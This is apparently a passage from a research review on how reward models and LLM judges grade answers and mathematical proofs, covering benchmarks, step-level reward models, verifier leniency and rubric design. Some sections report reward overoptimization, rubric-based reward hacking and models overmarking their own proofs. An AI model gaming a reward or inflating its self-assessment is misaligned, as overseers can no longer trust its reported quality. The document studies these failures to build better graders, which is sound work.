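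- **Precise instructions.** The wrong answers break a rule that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Mathematics.** The wrong answers are natural errors. The researchers compared many answers to find the likely correct one, then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety.** The reward model has to tell appropriate refusals from answers that comply with a request they should refuse.
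- **Focus.** A language model slightly rewrote the request, so the resulting answers are off-topic for the original.

A sixth group, called "Ties", has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and partly on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 5.0, "green" 4.1 and a wrong answer 3.8, both right answers beat the wrong one, but the gap between them (0.9) is larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer (0.3). A model trained on these scores could gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from the wrong answer to "green".

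The best results in June 2025 were close together, although judges and reward models had different strengths.

| Grader | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.2 |
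| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |

Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The new format explains some of that drop, because scoring the right answer above three wrong ones is harder than scoring it above one. The gap formula converts a score of 41.9% on this benchmark to about 66% on pairs, which is still poor for rules that a short program can check.

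### Reward models that score each step

A single score does not show where a solution goes wrong. Process reward models score each step of a solution, often as a probability that the reasoning is correct so far. A common way to get an overall score is to multiply the step scores. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and if one step drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.25. The product also penalises length. A sound solution with 70 steps at 0.98 would get 0.24, slightly less than the flawed ten-step one. The geometric mean avoids that problem but reduces the effect of the flaw, giving the flawed solution 0.87 and the sound ones 0.98.

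The main test of these models is whether they can find the first wrong step. Later steps are hard to label because a step may follow correctly from a false result. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore defines correctness for the whole solution up to a given step, so once an error appears, the solution remains wrong however many steps follow. To locate the first error from step scores, researchers pick a threshold, such as 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), and report the first step that scores below it. If no step does, they count the solution as correct.

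ProcessBench, from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. One problem asks for an angle $n$ between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign. The grader has to identify that step as the first error. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. A grader that passes every solution therefore scores 0, while one that finds the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and passes 86.1% of error-free ones scores 44.3.

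Right answers with wrong reasoning were common in the harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found an error in 3.5% for the school exercises and 51.8% for the hardest set of problems. The benchmark may still be easier than real grading. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five experts agreed on the first error, and those probably included many of the most ambiguous cases.

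### What the step labels teach

Training a step-level reward model requires a label for every step, and expert labels are expensive. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and checks whether it reaches the right final answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a version that counted a step as correct if any of eight attempts succeeded. This measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If each attempt has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will be labeled correct.

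Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on three kinds of label. They measured how well each model found the first error on ProcessBench and how often it picked a correct final answer from eight attempts.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Correct final answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution eight times | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
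| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better, at 66.2%. The test that involves choosing among eight answers also checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalise a reward model for accepting bad reasoning, and a good result is weak evidence that the model can recognise a near miss.

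Human labels still seem valuable. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that its method improved on a reward model trained in the same setup. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, released in January 2025 and trained with much more step-level supervision, had the best overall ProcessBench score in the paper's comparison.

### Harder tests of the first error

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems, most of which required proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps. The largest Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

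Stronger models' errors can be harder to spot, but the stricter labels may also have contributed to the drop. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it lacks enough justification or relies on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues call 37.3 worse than random guessing, which they put at 50. That comparison is too harsh, because a grader guessing at random would rarely name the right step in a solution with about nine steps.

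Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model prompted to look for errors, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Its two published measures imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. It had a balanced accuracy of 90% when deciding whether a solution contained any error, but scored 71% at identifying the first one. That 71% rose to 77% when it had to judge every step separately.

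PRMBench uses errors that a language model inserted into correct solutions from PRM800K, a large public collection of human step labels. Graders have to judge every step. Many step-level reward models were trained on PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves them out of its PRMBench comparison. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the search for the first error to logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

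### Which tests predict the trained model

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and see whether the language model improves, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* calls this prohibitively expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper tests that predict the result. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained language model, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of different quality.

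Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 designs for reward model tests in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. Overoptimization happens when a model keeps gaining reward while its real quality stalls or falls. To measure overoptimization, they generated up to 1,024 answers to each mathematics problem with a language model, used the reward model to pick one, and tracked how far the reward model's scores diverged from true accuracy as the number of answers grew. They did this for 14 reward models and measured how well each test predicted the divergence using $r^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction.

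| Right answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| One from GPT-4o, in three styles | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 |

The design in the top row, which the original RewardBench used for mathematics, was almost useless. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length alone. The design in the second row, which resembles RM-Bench, removes that shortcut, but its three versions of one wrong answer all contain the same mistake. A test needs answers that are similar in style and length but contain many different errors. The slides for *Rethinking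 Reward Model Evaluation* similarly advise that, on a fixed budget, adding answers per request helps more than adding requests.

With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.82 and 0.94 may be due to chance, though their difference from 0.03 is not. Kim and colleagues also found that the tests that best predicted overoptimization were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for overoptimization but 0.74 for reinforcement learning, where another design exceeded 0.83.

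A reward model's benchmark score predicts results better when developers use the model to choose among answers than when they use it for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and results when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced much worse models, mainly because they had been built on a different starting model from the one being trained. Developers can use a benchmark score to rule out a bad reward model, but not to identify the best one for a particular training run.

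### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

A test that weights every pair equally may also measure the wrong thing, because training favors high-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of an answer with score $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

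Suppose the scores and the true quality of the original model's answers are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers by score ends up with 63% of the probability, and the bottom half with less than 1%. The average true quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$. Before training, the average is 0.50.

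| How the reward model ranks the answers | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| All in the right order | 0.90 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.60 |
| Answers of quality 0.5–0.6 swapped with those of 0.9–1.0 | 0.65 |

Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers barely reduces the improvement, while reversing the best half removes three-quarters of it. The last row is closest to the problem of partially correct work. Its error affects only a fifth of the answers, but it gives middling ones the top scores. The improvement therefore depends on accuracy among the answers that the reward model scores highest, whatever their true quality. A test that sorts answers only by the expert's grade can fail to measure this accuracy.

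The calculation assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores and that training reaches its ideal end point. Neither is true in practice, but the general conclusion holds whenever training strongly favours high scores.

The researchers also tried to make the reward more accurate for the best answers. They used rubrics as rewards. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of weighted yes/no criteria for each request, a smaller model checked the answer against them, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met. Two very good answers often meet the same criteria and get the same reward, so GPT-4.1 compared strong answers and added criteria based on their differences. For one medical question, the new criterion was whether the answer said that the patient needed urgent imaging.

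| Rubric | Accuracy on pairs of stronger answers | Accuracy on pairs of weaker answers | Wins after training, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of very good answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| The same, with more varied answers | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

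Ties count as errors here, so a rubric that scores below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. The results broadly support the theory, since training improved most with the rubrics that were better at separating strong answers, but the most accurate rubric on those pairs did not produce the best model. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences used to measure their accuracy, and judged the wins, which favours rubrics that match its preferences. A separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts showed a smaller improvement, from 0.30 to 0.35.

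More detailed rubrics will not necessarily catch a single error in an otherwise good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 requests and found that most of the reward was for including something and comparatively little was for avoiding mistakes. Under such a rubric, a sound answer and a copy with one added false statement can easily get the same score.

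## Why a grader passes work with a serious flaw

A flawed proof can get a high score because the grader may miss the flaw (a detection error) or notice it but deduct too few points (a severity error). Gemini 3 Pro made a severity error in the run where it called the flaw in the Problem 5 proof a typographical slip. A better rubric might have corrected that score, but rules about how much to deduct don't help when the grader hasn't found the flaw.

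### Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions and judge one another's answers. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question, each model judged up to eight answers from every model, half of them wrong where possible. It explained its reasoning without seeing the correct answer, then returned "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers checked this verdict only against whether the final answer was correct.

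Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to reject. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only questions that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder questions do not explain the difference.

Suppose half of all answers are wrong and the verifier passes 95% of the right ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, a quarter of the answers it passes are wrong. If it rejects only 17% of them, nearly half of the answers it passes are wrong, which is little better than having no verifier.

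In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question asks for the probability that the sum is even. Only one of these primes, 2, is even, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick an odd prime (25 in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and got a probability of 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, did everything else correctly, and got 25/36. The verifier repeated GPT-4o's false claim that both numbers must be odd, and passed the answer.

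A weak model's mistake often leads to a contradiction that a verifier can detect without solving the problem. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of its argument is consistent with it. To check this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These obvious faults were rarer in answers from stronger models.

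Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the trend. When the key is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the correct answer, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed a mistake. But if the verifier still caught 68% of real mistakes, three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes would have to be correct answers to explain the whole fall in the catch rate from 68% to 17%.

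Problem difficulty mainly affected how well verifiers recognised correct answers. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong. In one case the correct probability was 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections involved this kind of mistake. Difficulty did not consistently affect how often verifiers rejected wrong answers, although two models with extended reasoning rejected more of them on easier problems. Even those two rejected fewer wrong answers when the author was stronger.

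These verifiers date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones will have different error rates. There is still a risk that a grader tested on an older model's mistakes will look more reliable than it is when grading a newer model's.

False acceptances are also common outside mathematics. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

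### Repeating the mistake or repairing it

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models judged olympiad proofs without reference solutions or rubrics. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other four were smaller open models. On two of the three sets of proofs, only a human grade of 7 counted as correct, so some of the "incorrect" proofs had only small flaws.

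Naik and colleagues describe two ways in which models passed flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted an invalid combination of inequalities without examining it. At other times the model supplied the missing argument itself. When a proof left its case analysis incomplete, GPT-OSS-120B made up the justification and passed the proof. The researchers say both patterns were common in all the models, but they give no counts.

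*LogicGraph* (2026) gives a simpler example of a judge filling in a missing step. A solution to a logic puzzle derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The puzzle supplied the rule, so a human grader might not deduct much for leaving it out. Filling in a missing step is a more serious grading error when that step is the hard part of the proof.

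An automated judge may also pass a flawed proof because it doesn't check whether the statement to be proved is true. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) included an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human experts gave the attempted proofs 0, but nearly every automated judge gave them 0.9 out of 1, even though some of the proofs relied on an invented property of polynomials in two variables.

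### What twelve prompts could find

Naik and colleagues used 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench to test whether GPT-OSS-120B was unable to find the errors or had merely not looked for them. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each proof using a reference solution and rubric, and the researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. Claude Code, a coding agent, then repeatedly revised a set of prompts so that, for each error, at least one would lead GPT-OSS-120B to find it. A prompt got credit only if GPT-OSS-120B, in a separate query, judged that the error it had found matched the description.

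The search produced 12 prompts. One tells the model to try to disprove every lemma with a small counterexample, and another tells it to check whether each "therefore" follows. A third, called Proof Repair, uses the model's habit of filling gaps in a proof to find those gaps. It tells the model to identify what would have to change to make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if anything would.

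Together, the prompts exposed 137 of the 140 errors (135 according to the paper's introduction). The strictest prompt, an instruction to assume that a proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, exposed 108 by itself.

The combined figure is less impressive than it looks, because an error counts as found if any one of the 12 prompts finds it. If each prompt independently had a 30% chance of finding a given error, all 12 would miss it 1.4% of the time, or about 2 errors in 140. The search also used the same 140 proofs as the test, and some prompts contain hints that may come from particular proofs, such as a reminder about what happens when an edge is removed from a star-shaped graph.

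The prompts worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, a model from another developer, than with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the proofs, and about 117 of its reports matched the descriptions. Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in 90, of which about 76 matched, so it found only a little over half of the known errors.

Strict prompts also rejected sound proofs. On the full benchmark, one of the 12 rejected 37.3% of them. In an earlier test, a strict step-by-step prompt cut false acceptances almost to zero for most models, but it rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points. (Naik and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false negative", while Zhou and colleagues call it a "false positive".)

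A second search looked for prompts that would also let sound proofs through. It produced a vote of 12 calls to the model, with one general prompt run five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. The table shows why this works better than requiring all 12 to accept. It assumes that each call accepts a sound proof 85% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, independently of the others.

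| Rule for passing a proof | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One call accepts it | 85% | 50% |
| All 12 calls accept it | 14% | 0.02% |
| At least 8 of 12 accept it | 98% | 19% |

Real calls to one model share many mistakes, so the actual gains were smaller. The vote raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and the share of proofs that got the same verdict in three runs by up to 15.9 points. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the vote passed 14% of the flawed proofs, matching Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 on its high setting passed 5%.

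Running the 12 prompts separately worked better than running the best one 12 times or merging them all into one long prompt. The merged prompt did about as well as an ordinary one, even though it contained every instruction from the separate calls, so part of the model's difficulty seems to be carrying out many checks in one pass.

### Noticing the flaw and taking off too little

In Gonzalez and colleagues' benchmark, five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts graded them on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed most closely with the experts but still passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed.

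One problem asks for the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The dual has a vertex for each region of the drawing. The construction requires a connected graph, and the experts gave 0.5 to proofs that never assumed this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a detection error on one of these proofs, giving it 0.9 and praising its structure without mentioning the missing assumption.

The clearest severity errors were on responses that contained only the restated problem and a software error message. The experts gave all of these responses 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one of them 0.5 for including the problem and formatting it properly, even though it wrote that the response "contains no mathematical argument."

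In the main experiment, the judges had to return a score before they wrote an explanation, so they may have found some flaws only after the score was fixed. Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs that allowed written analysis. They report that judges in those runs often named serious flaws and still gave generous scores, but they give no rate.

Experts can be inconsistent about severity too. One wrote "The solution is wrong" about an answer to a Venn diagram question but gave it a score of 0.75.

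To decide what a gap should cost, a grader needs to know whether the author's approach could have worked and how much was left to do. Suppose the task is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and a student writes:

> Suppose there are only finitely many, $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Let $N = 4p_1p_2\cdots p_n - 1$. Then $N$ leaves remainder 3, so it has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. This factor is not on the list, because every prime on the list divides $N + 1$. This is a contradiction.

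Every statement that follows from the assumption is correct, but the student gives no reason why $N$ must have such a prime factor. $N$ is odd, so its prime factors leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If they all left remainder 1, their product, $N$, would too.

One expert might take off 1 point out of 7, because the gap takes one line to fill and many students who write this will know the reason. Another might take off 5, because the rest of the proof is Euclid's well-known argument with a different $N$, which makes the missing reason the only new idea in the problem. The student may also believe a false general rule, that a number always has a prime factor with the same remainder. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Scores of 6 and 2 are both defensible unless the rubric specifies what this step is worth.

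Suppose instead that the task is about primes that leave remainder 1, and the student uses $N = 4p_1p_2\cdots p_n + 1$ with the same wording. The theorem is still true, but this argument fails. If the list contains only 5, then $N = 21 = 3 \cdot 7$, and neither factor leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The standard proof uses $(2p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^2 + 1$ instead. A grader that knows the theorem is true could easily mistake the gap for a missing detail and deduct 1 point, even though the argument needs a different number. This is an example of the difficulty that Mahdavi and colleagues describe in grading an attempt that takes an unfamiliar route.

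Even a detailed rubric can leave such decisions to the grader. One of Gonzalez and colleagues' rubrics covers a proof that applies a condition about sets of exactly $n/2$ vertices to larger sets. The proof gets 0.9 if the author clearly meant to take a subset of the right size, and 0.75 otherwise. With a pass mark of 0.9, a proof with this omission passes or fails depending on what the grader thinks the author meant.

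Graders also need a rule for errors that affect later steps. A grader that scores each rubric item separately could miss the knock-on deductions that Ospanov and colleagues used in Trojan-Bench, and so be too lenient. Ma and colleagues found that their own grader could be too harsh. It could fail a proof on several checkpoints because of a single conceptual error and then deduct more for a "major error", which sometimes left a partly correct solution with 0 out of 7. It could also treat a long chain of later steps as unproved because of a mislabelled point. Mahinpei and colleagues also saw their model penalise flaws too harshly after correctly spotting them.

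### Weighing the explanations

Graders may pass flawed work partly because they lack mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well models solve problems and how well they check solutions, and it was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. But being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee good checking. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both gave the right answer nearly every time, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. Lack of ability is a likelier explanation on hard problems, where the best verifiers levelled off at around 65% to 70%.

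The best evidence for a lack of attention, rather than a lack of ability, is a model that catches a flaw in one place and misses it in another. Qwen2.5-72B did this with the primes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-5, which checked proofs in a simple formal language where each step names its rule. The rules require a separate line to cancel a double negation. GPT-5 correctly objected several times when a proof left this line out, but it did not do so consistently.

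Naik and colleagues also conclude from their 12 prompts that small models can check these proofs but ordinary prompts fail to bring out that ability. Their evidence is good for GPT-OSS-120B and weaker for Qwen3.5-35B, which missed nearly half of the errors. The clearest examples of inattention also involve simple mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how graders handle a false lemma that an expert would need an hour to refute.

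Polish seems to matter less for the strongest judges. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that style can sway reward models, but Gonzalez and colleagues found only weak correlations between a judge's scores and the density of mathematical notation in a proof: 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.04 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The largest accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, and some of that may arise because better proofs contain more formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no sign of this bias but still passed many failing proofs. Notation is a crude measure of polish, though, and doesn't capture the consistency that made GPT-4o's wrong answer about the primes convincing.

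A vague rubric can explain why a grader misjudges how serious a flaw is, but not why it overlooks a false step. Adding a rubric cut the mean absolute error of Mahdavi and colleagues' grader by about a third on one set of proofs and a fifth on the other, which suggests that clearer rules for partial credit help. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that rubrics have little influence, because GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with one rubric and 0.67 with another, but their comparison does not show whether a specific rubric works better than a vague one. Both rubrics were detailed, and the second mainly added limits on advanced theorems that the experts had not been told to apply. The lenient judges remained lenient when they could only pass or fail a proof, so the choice among six scores was not the main cause of their leniency.

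Researchers could separate the explanations by taking proofs that a grader has wrongly passed and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the grader now gets it right |
|---|---|
| Show the flawed step alone, with the facts it relies on | Lack of attention |
| Use a model that is better at solving such problems | Lack of ability |
| Rewrite the proof in a plain style and keep the flaw | Polish |
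| State in the rubric what this kind of flaw costs | Vague rubric |

The same changes should also be made to sound proofs, to check whether the grader has become more attentive or has just started rejecting everything. A model that is shown a single step and asked whether it is valid may report an error even when there is none.

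## Improving the grader and choosing what people check

Users can seldom change a model's abilities, but they can choose which model grades, what its prompt contains, how generously it should give partial credit and how many times it grades each piece of work. Some mistakes will remain whatever they choose, so someone also has to decide which work an expert should check.

### What a rubric and a reference solution add

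The fullest comparison of these choices uses ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues released in October 2025. Three models attempted 145 competition problems, and experts graded the attempts from 0 to 7. The researchers then had six models grade proofs, varying the material in the prompt. The table gives the mean absolute error for five of the models, with the bias in parentheses.

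| Grading model | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With rubric | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
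| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Most of the gain came with the rubric. Of the six models, only o3 did better when it was given the reference solution as well. Adding the reference solution made every model give higher scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This helped o3, which had been too strict, but left the other five too lenient. The best combination therefore depends on the model, and the only way to find it is to test the grader on work that experts have already marked.

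Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the material in the prompt, but their figures don't clearly support that. With a rubric, the best model's error was 0.8 points lower than the worst model's, while adding a rubric cut GPT-4o's error by 1.2 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 1.5.

Part of the gain came from giving the grader the same rubric the experts used. When the researchers replaced it with a newly generated one, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the new rubric. That is still better than the 1.33 with only a reference solution, but it loses more than half of the rubric's benefit. The experts could also consult an AI-written assessment of each proof, which may have moved their grades closer to those of the automated graders.

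### Instructions and repeated grading

Strict instructions to penalise any departure from the rubric lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points for all three models given them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error fell from 1.34 to 1.23, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply a rubric flexibly, while weaker ones need firm rules. A simpler explanation is that lowering every score makes a lenient grader more accurate and an unbiased one less accurate. All three models ranked the proofs slightly less accurately with the strict instructions.

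Grading in two steps had a similar effect. The model first listed errors and decided whether the proof was correct, then gave a score. This made o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less lenient and a little more accurate, but o3 less accurate. Having a model criticise its own grade and then reconsider it changed little.

ProofGrader, the researchers' preferred grader, uses o3 with the rubric, the reference solution and flexible instructions, and takes the median of five runs. Its mean absolute error is 0.93 points, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run. Repetition helps so little because most of the error is the same in every run. Let $P$ be the part of the average squared error that stays the same and $R$ the part that varies. Then

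$$\text{one run} = P + R, \qquad \text{average of five runs} = P + \frac{R}{5}$$

The root-mean-square errors were 1.265 for one run and 1.169 for the average of five, which give $P \approx 1.31$ and $R \approx 0.29$. These values are rough because the published errors are averages over problems. They imply that about four-fifths of the squared error from a single run would remain no matter how many times o3 graded each proof.

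### The errors that remain

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs with large errors. Some overmarked proofs had the lemmas and conclusion expected under the rubric, but their central claim was false. One relied on a function never being negative, although direct counterexamples show that it can be. ProofGrader treated the false claim as one that only lacked justification, and gave partial credit for an invalid method.

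ProofGrader took points off some good proofs for abandoned work. For example, DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid argument. People grade the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also deducted points for the false start.

Without a rubric or reference solution, o3 overmarked proofs worth 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points. Some overmarking is inevitable at the bottom of the scale because scores can't go below 0, but this was far more than that. In a further test, two small models attempted 36 problems, and about 70% of their proofs deserved 0. o3's mean error across all these proofs was 0.49 with a rubric and reference solution and 1.76 without them. Giving every proof a 0 would have produced a mean error of about 0.85, roughly half of o3's error without the two documents.

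Models can also overmark their own work. With both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points and slightly undermarked o3's. But the other graders also scored Gemini's proofs about 0.7 points more generously than o3's, so roughly half of the difference may come from Gemini's proofs looking better than they are. o3 did not favour its own proofs, which it undermarked by 0.37 points.

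A constant bias doesn't matter when the grader only has to choose the best of several answers. ProofGrader scores proofs from 0 to 7, and its picks among 16 proofs averaged 4.14 points, close to the best possible. Its picks also beat those from a tournament in which o3 compared every pair of proofs, which takes 120 comparisons per problem.

### Strict or liberal partial credit

The same question about generosity arises in exams, where students' totals matter as well as the individual marks. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations grade 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. A strict grading policy required complete justification, while a liberal one gave credit for valid ideas even if the notation or presentation was poor. The table covers three of the six configurations.

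| Model | Policy | Mean error per question | Mean error in total | Correlation of totals with human totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Strict | 2.48 | 12.66 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Liberal | 1.88 | 8.00 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | Strict | 2.29 | 15.96 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | Liberal | 1.87 | 11.25 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 2.52 | 16.29 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Liberal | 2.02 | 11.14 | 0.46 |

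The liberal policy reduced the error for all six. Under the strict policy, ChatGPT's average errors on the seven questions add up to about 16 points, almost exactly its average error in the total, so nearly all of its errors for a given student must have gone in the same direction. Gemini's question errors under the liberal policy add up to 13.2 points, but its totals were off by only 8.0, so many of its errors cancelled out.

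Gemini's errors were lower under the liberal policy, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the lower errors don't show that it got better at telling strong students from weak ones. With only 28 students, the drop in correlation could be chance. Judging from the published figures, the students' totals spanned about 30 points, which would make their standard deviation about 7.5 if they were roughly normally distributed. Giving every student the class average would then have produced a root-mean-square error of about 7.5. Gemini's was 10.7 under the liberal policy, the lowest of all, so using the average would probably have been more accurate.

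Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, and tested it on the same exam. In a course with stricter human markers, the liberal policy might make the grades worse. They also warn that a liberal grader can credit reasoning that isn't there. They recommend giving credit only when the grader can point to the part of the answer that earned it.

### One rubric or separate criteria

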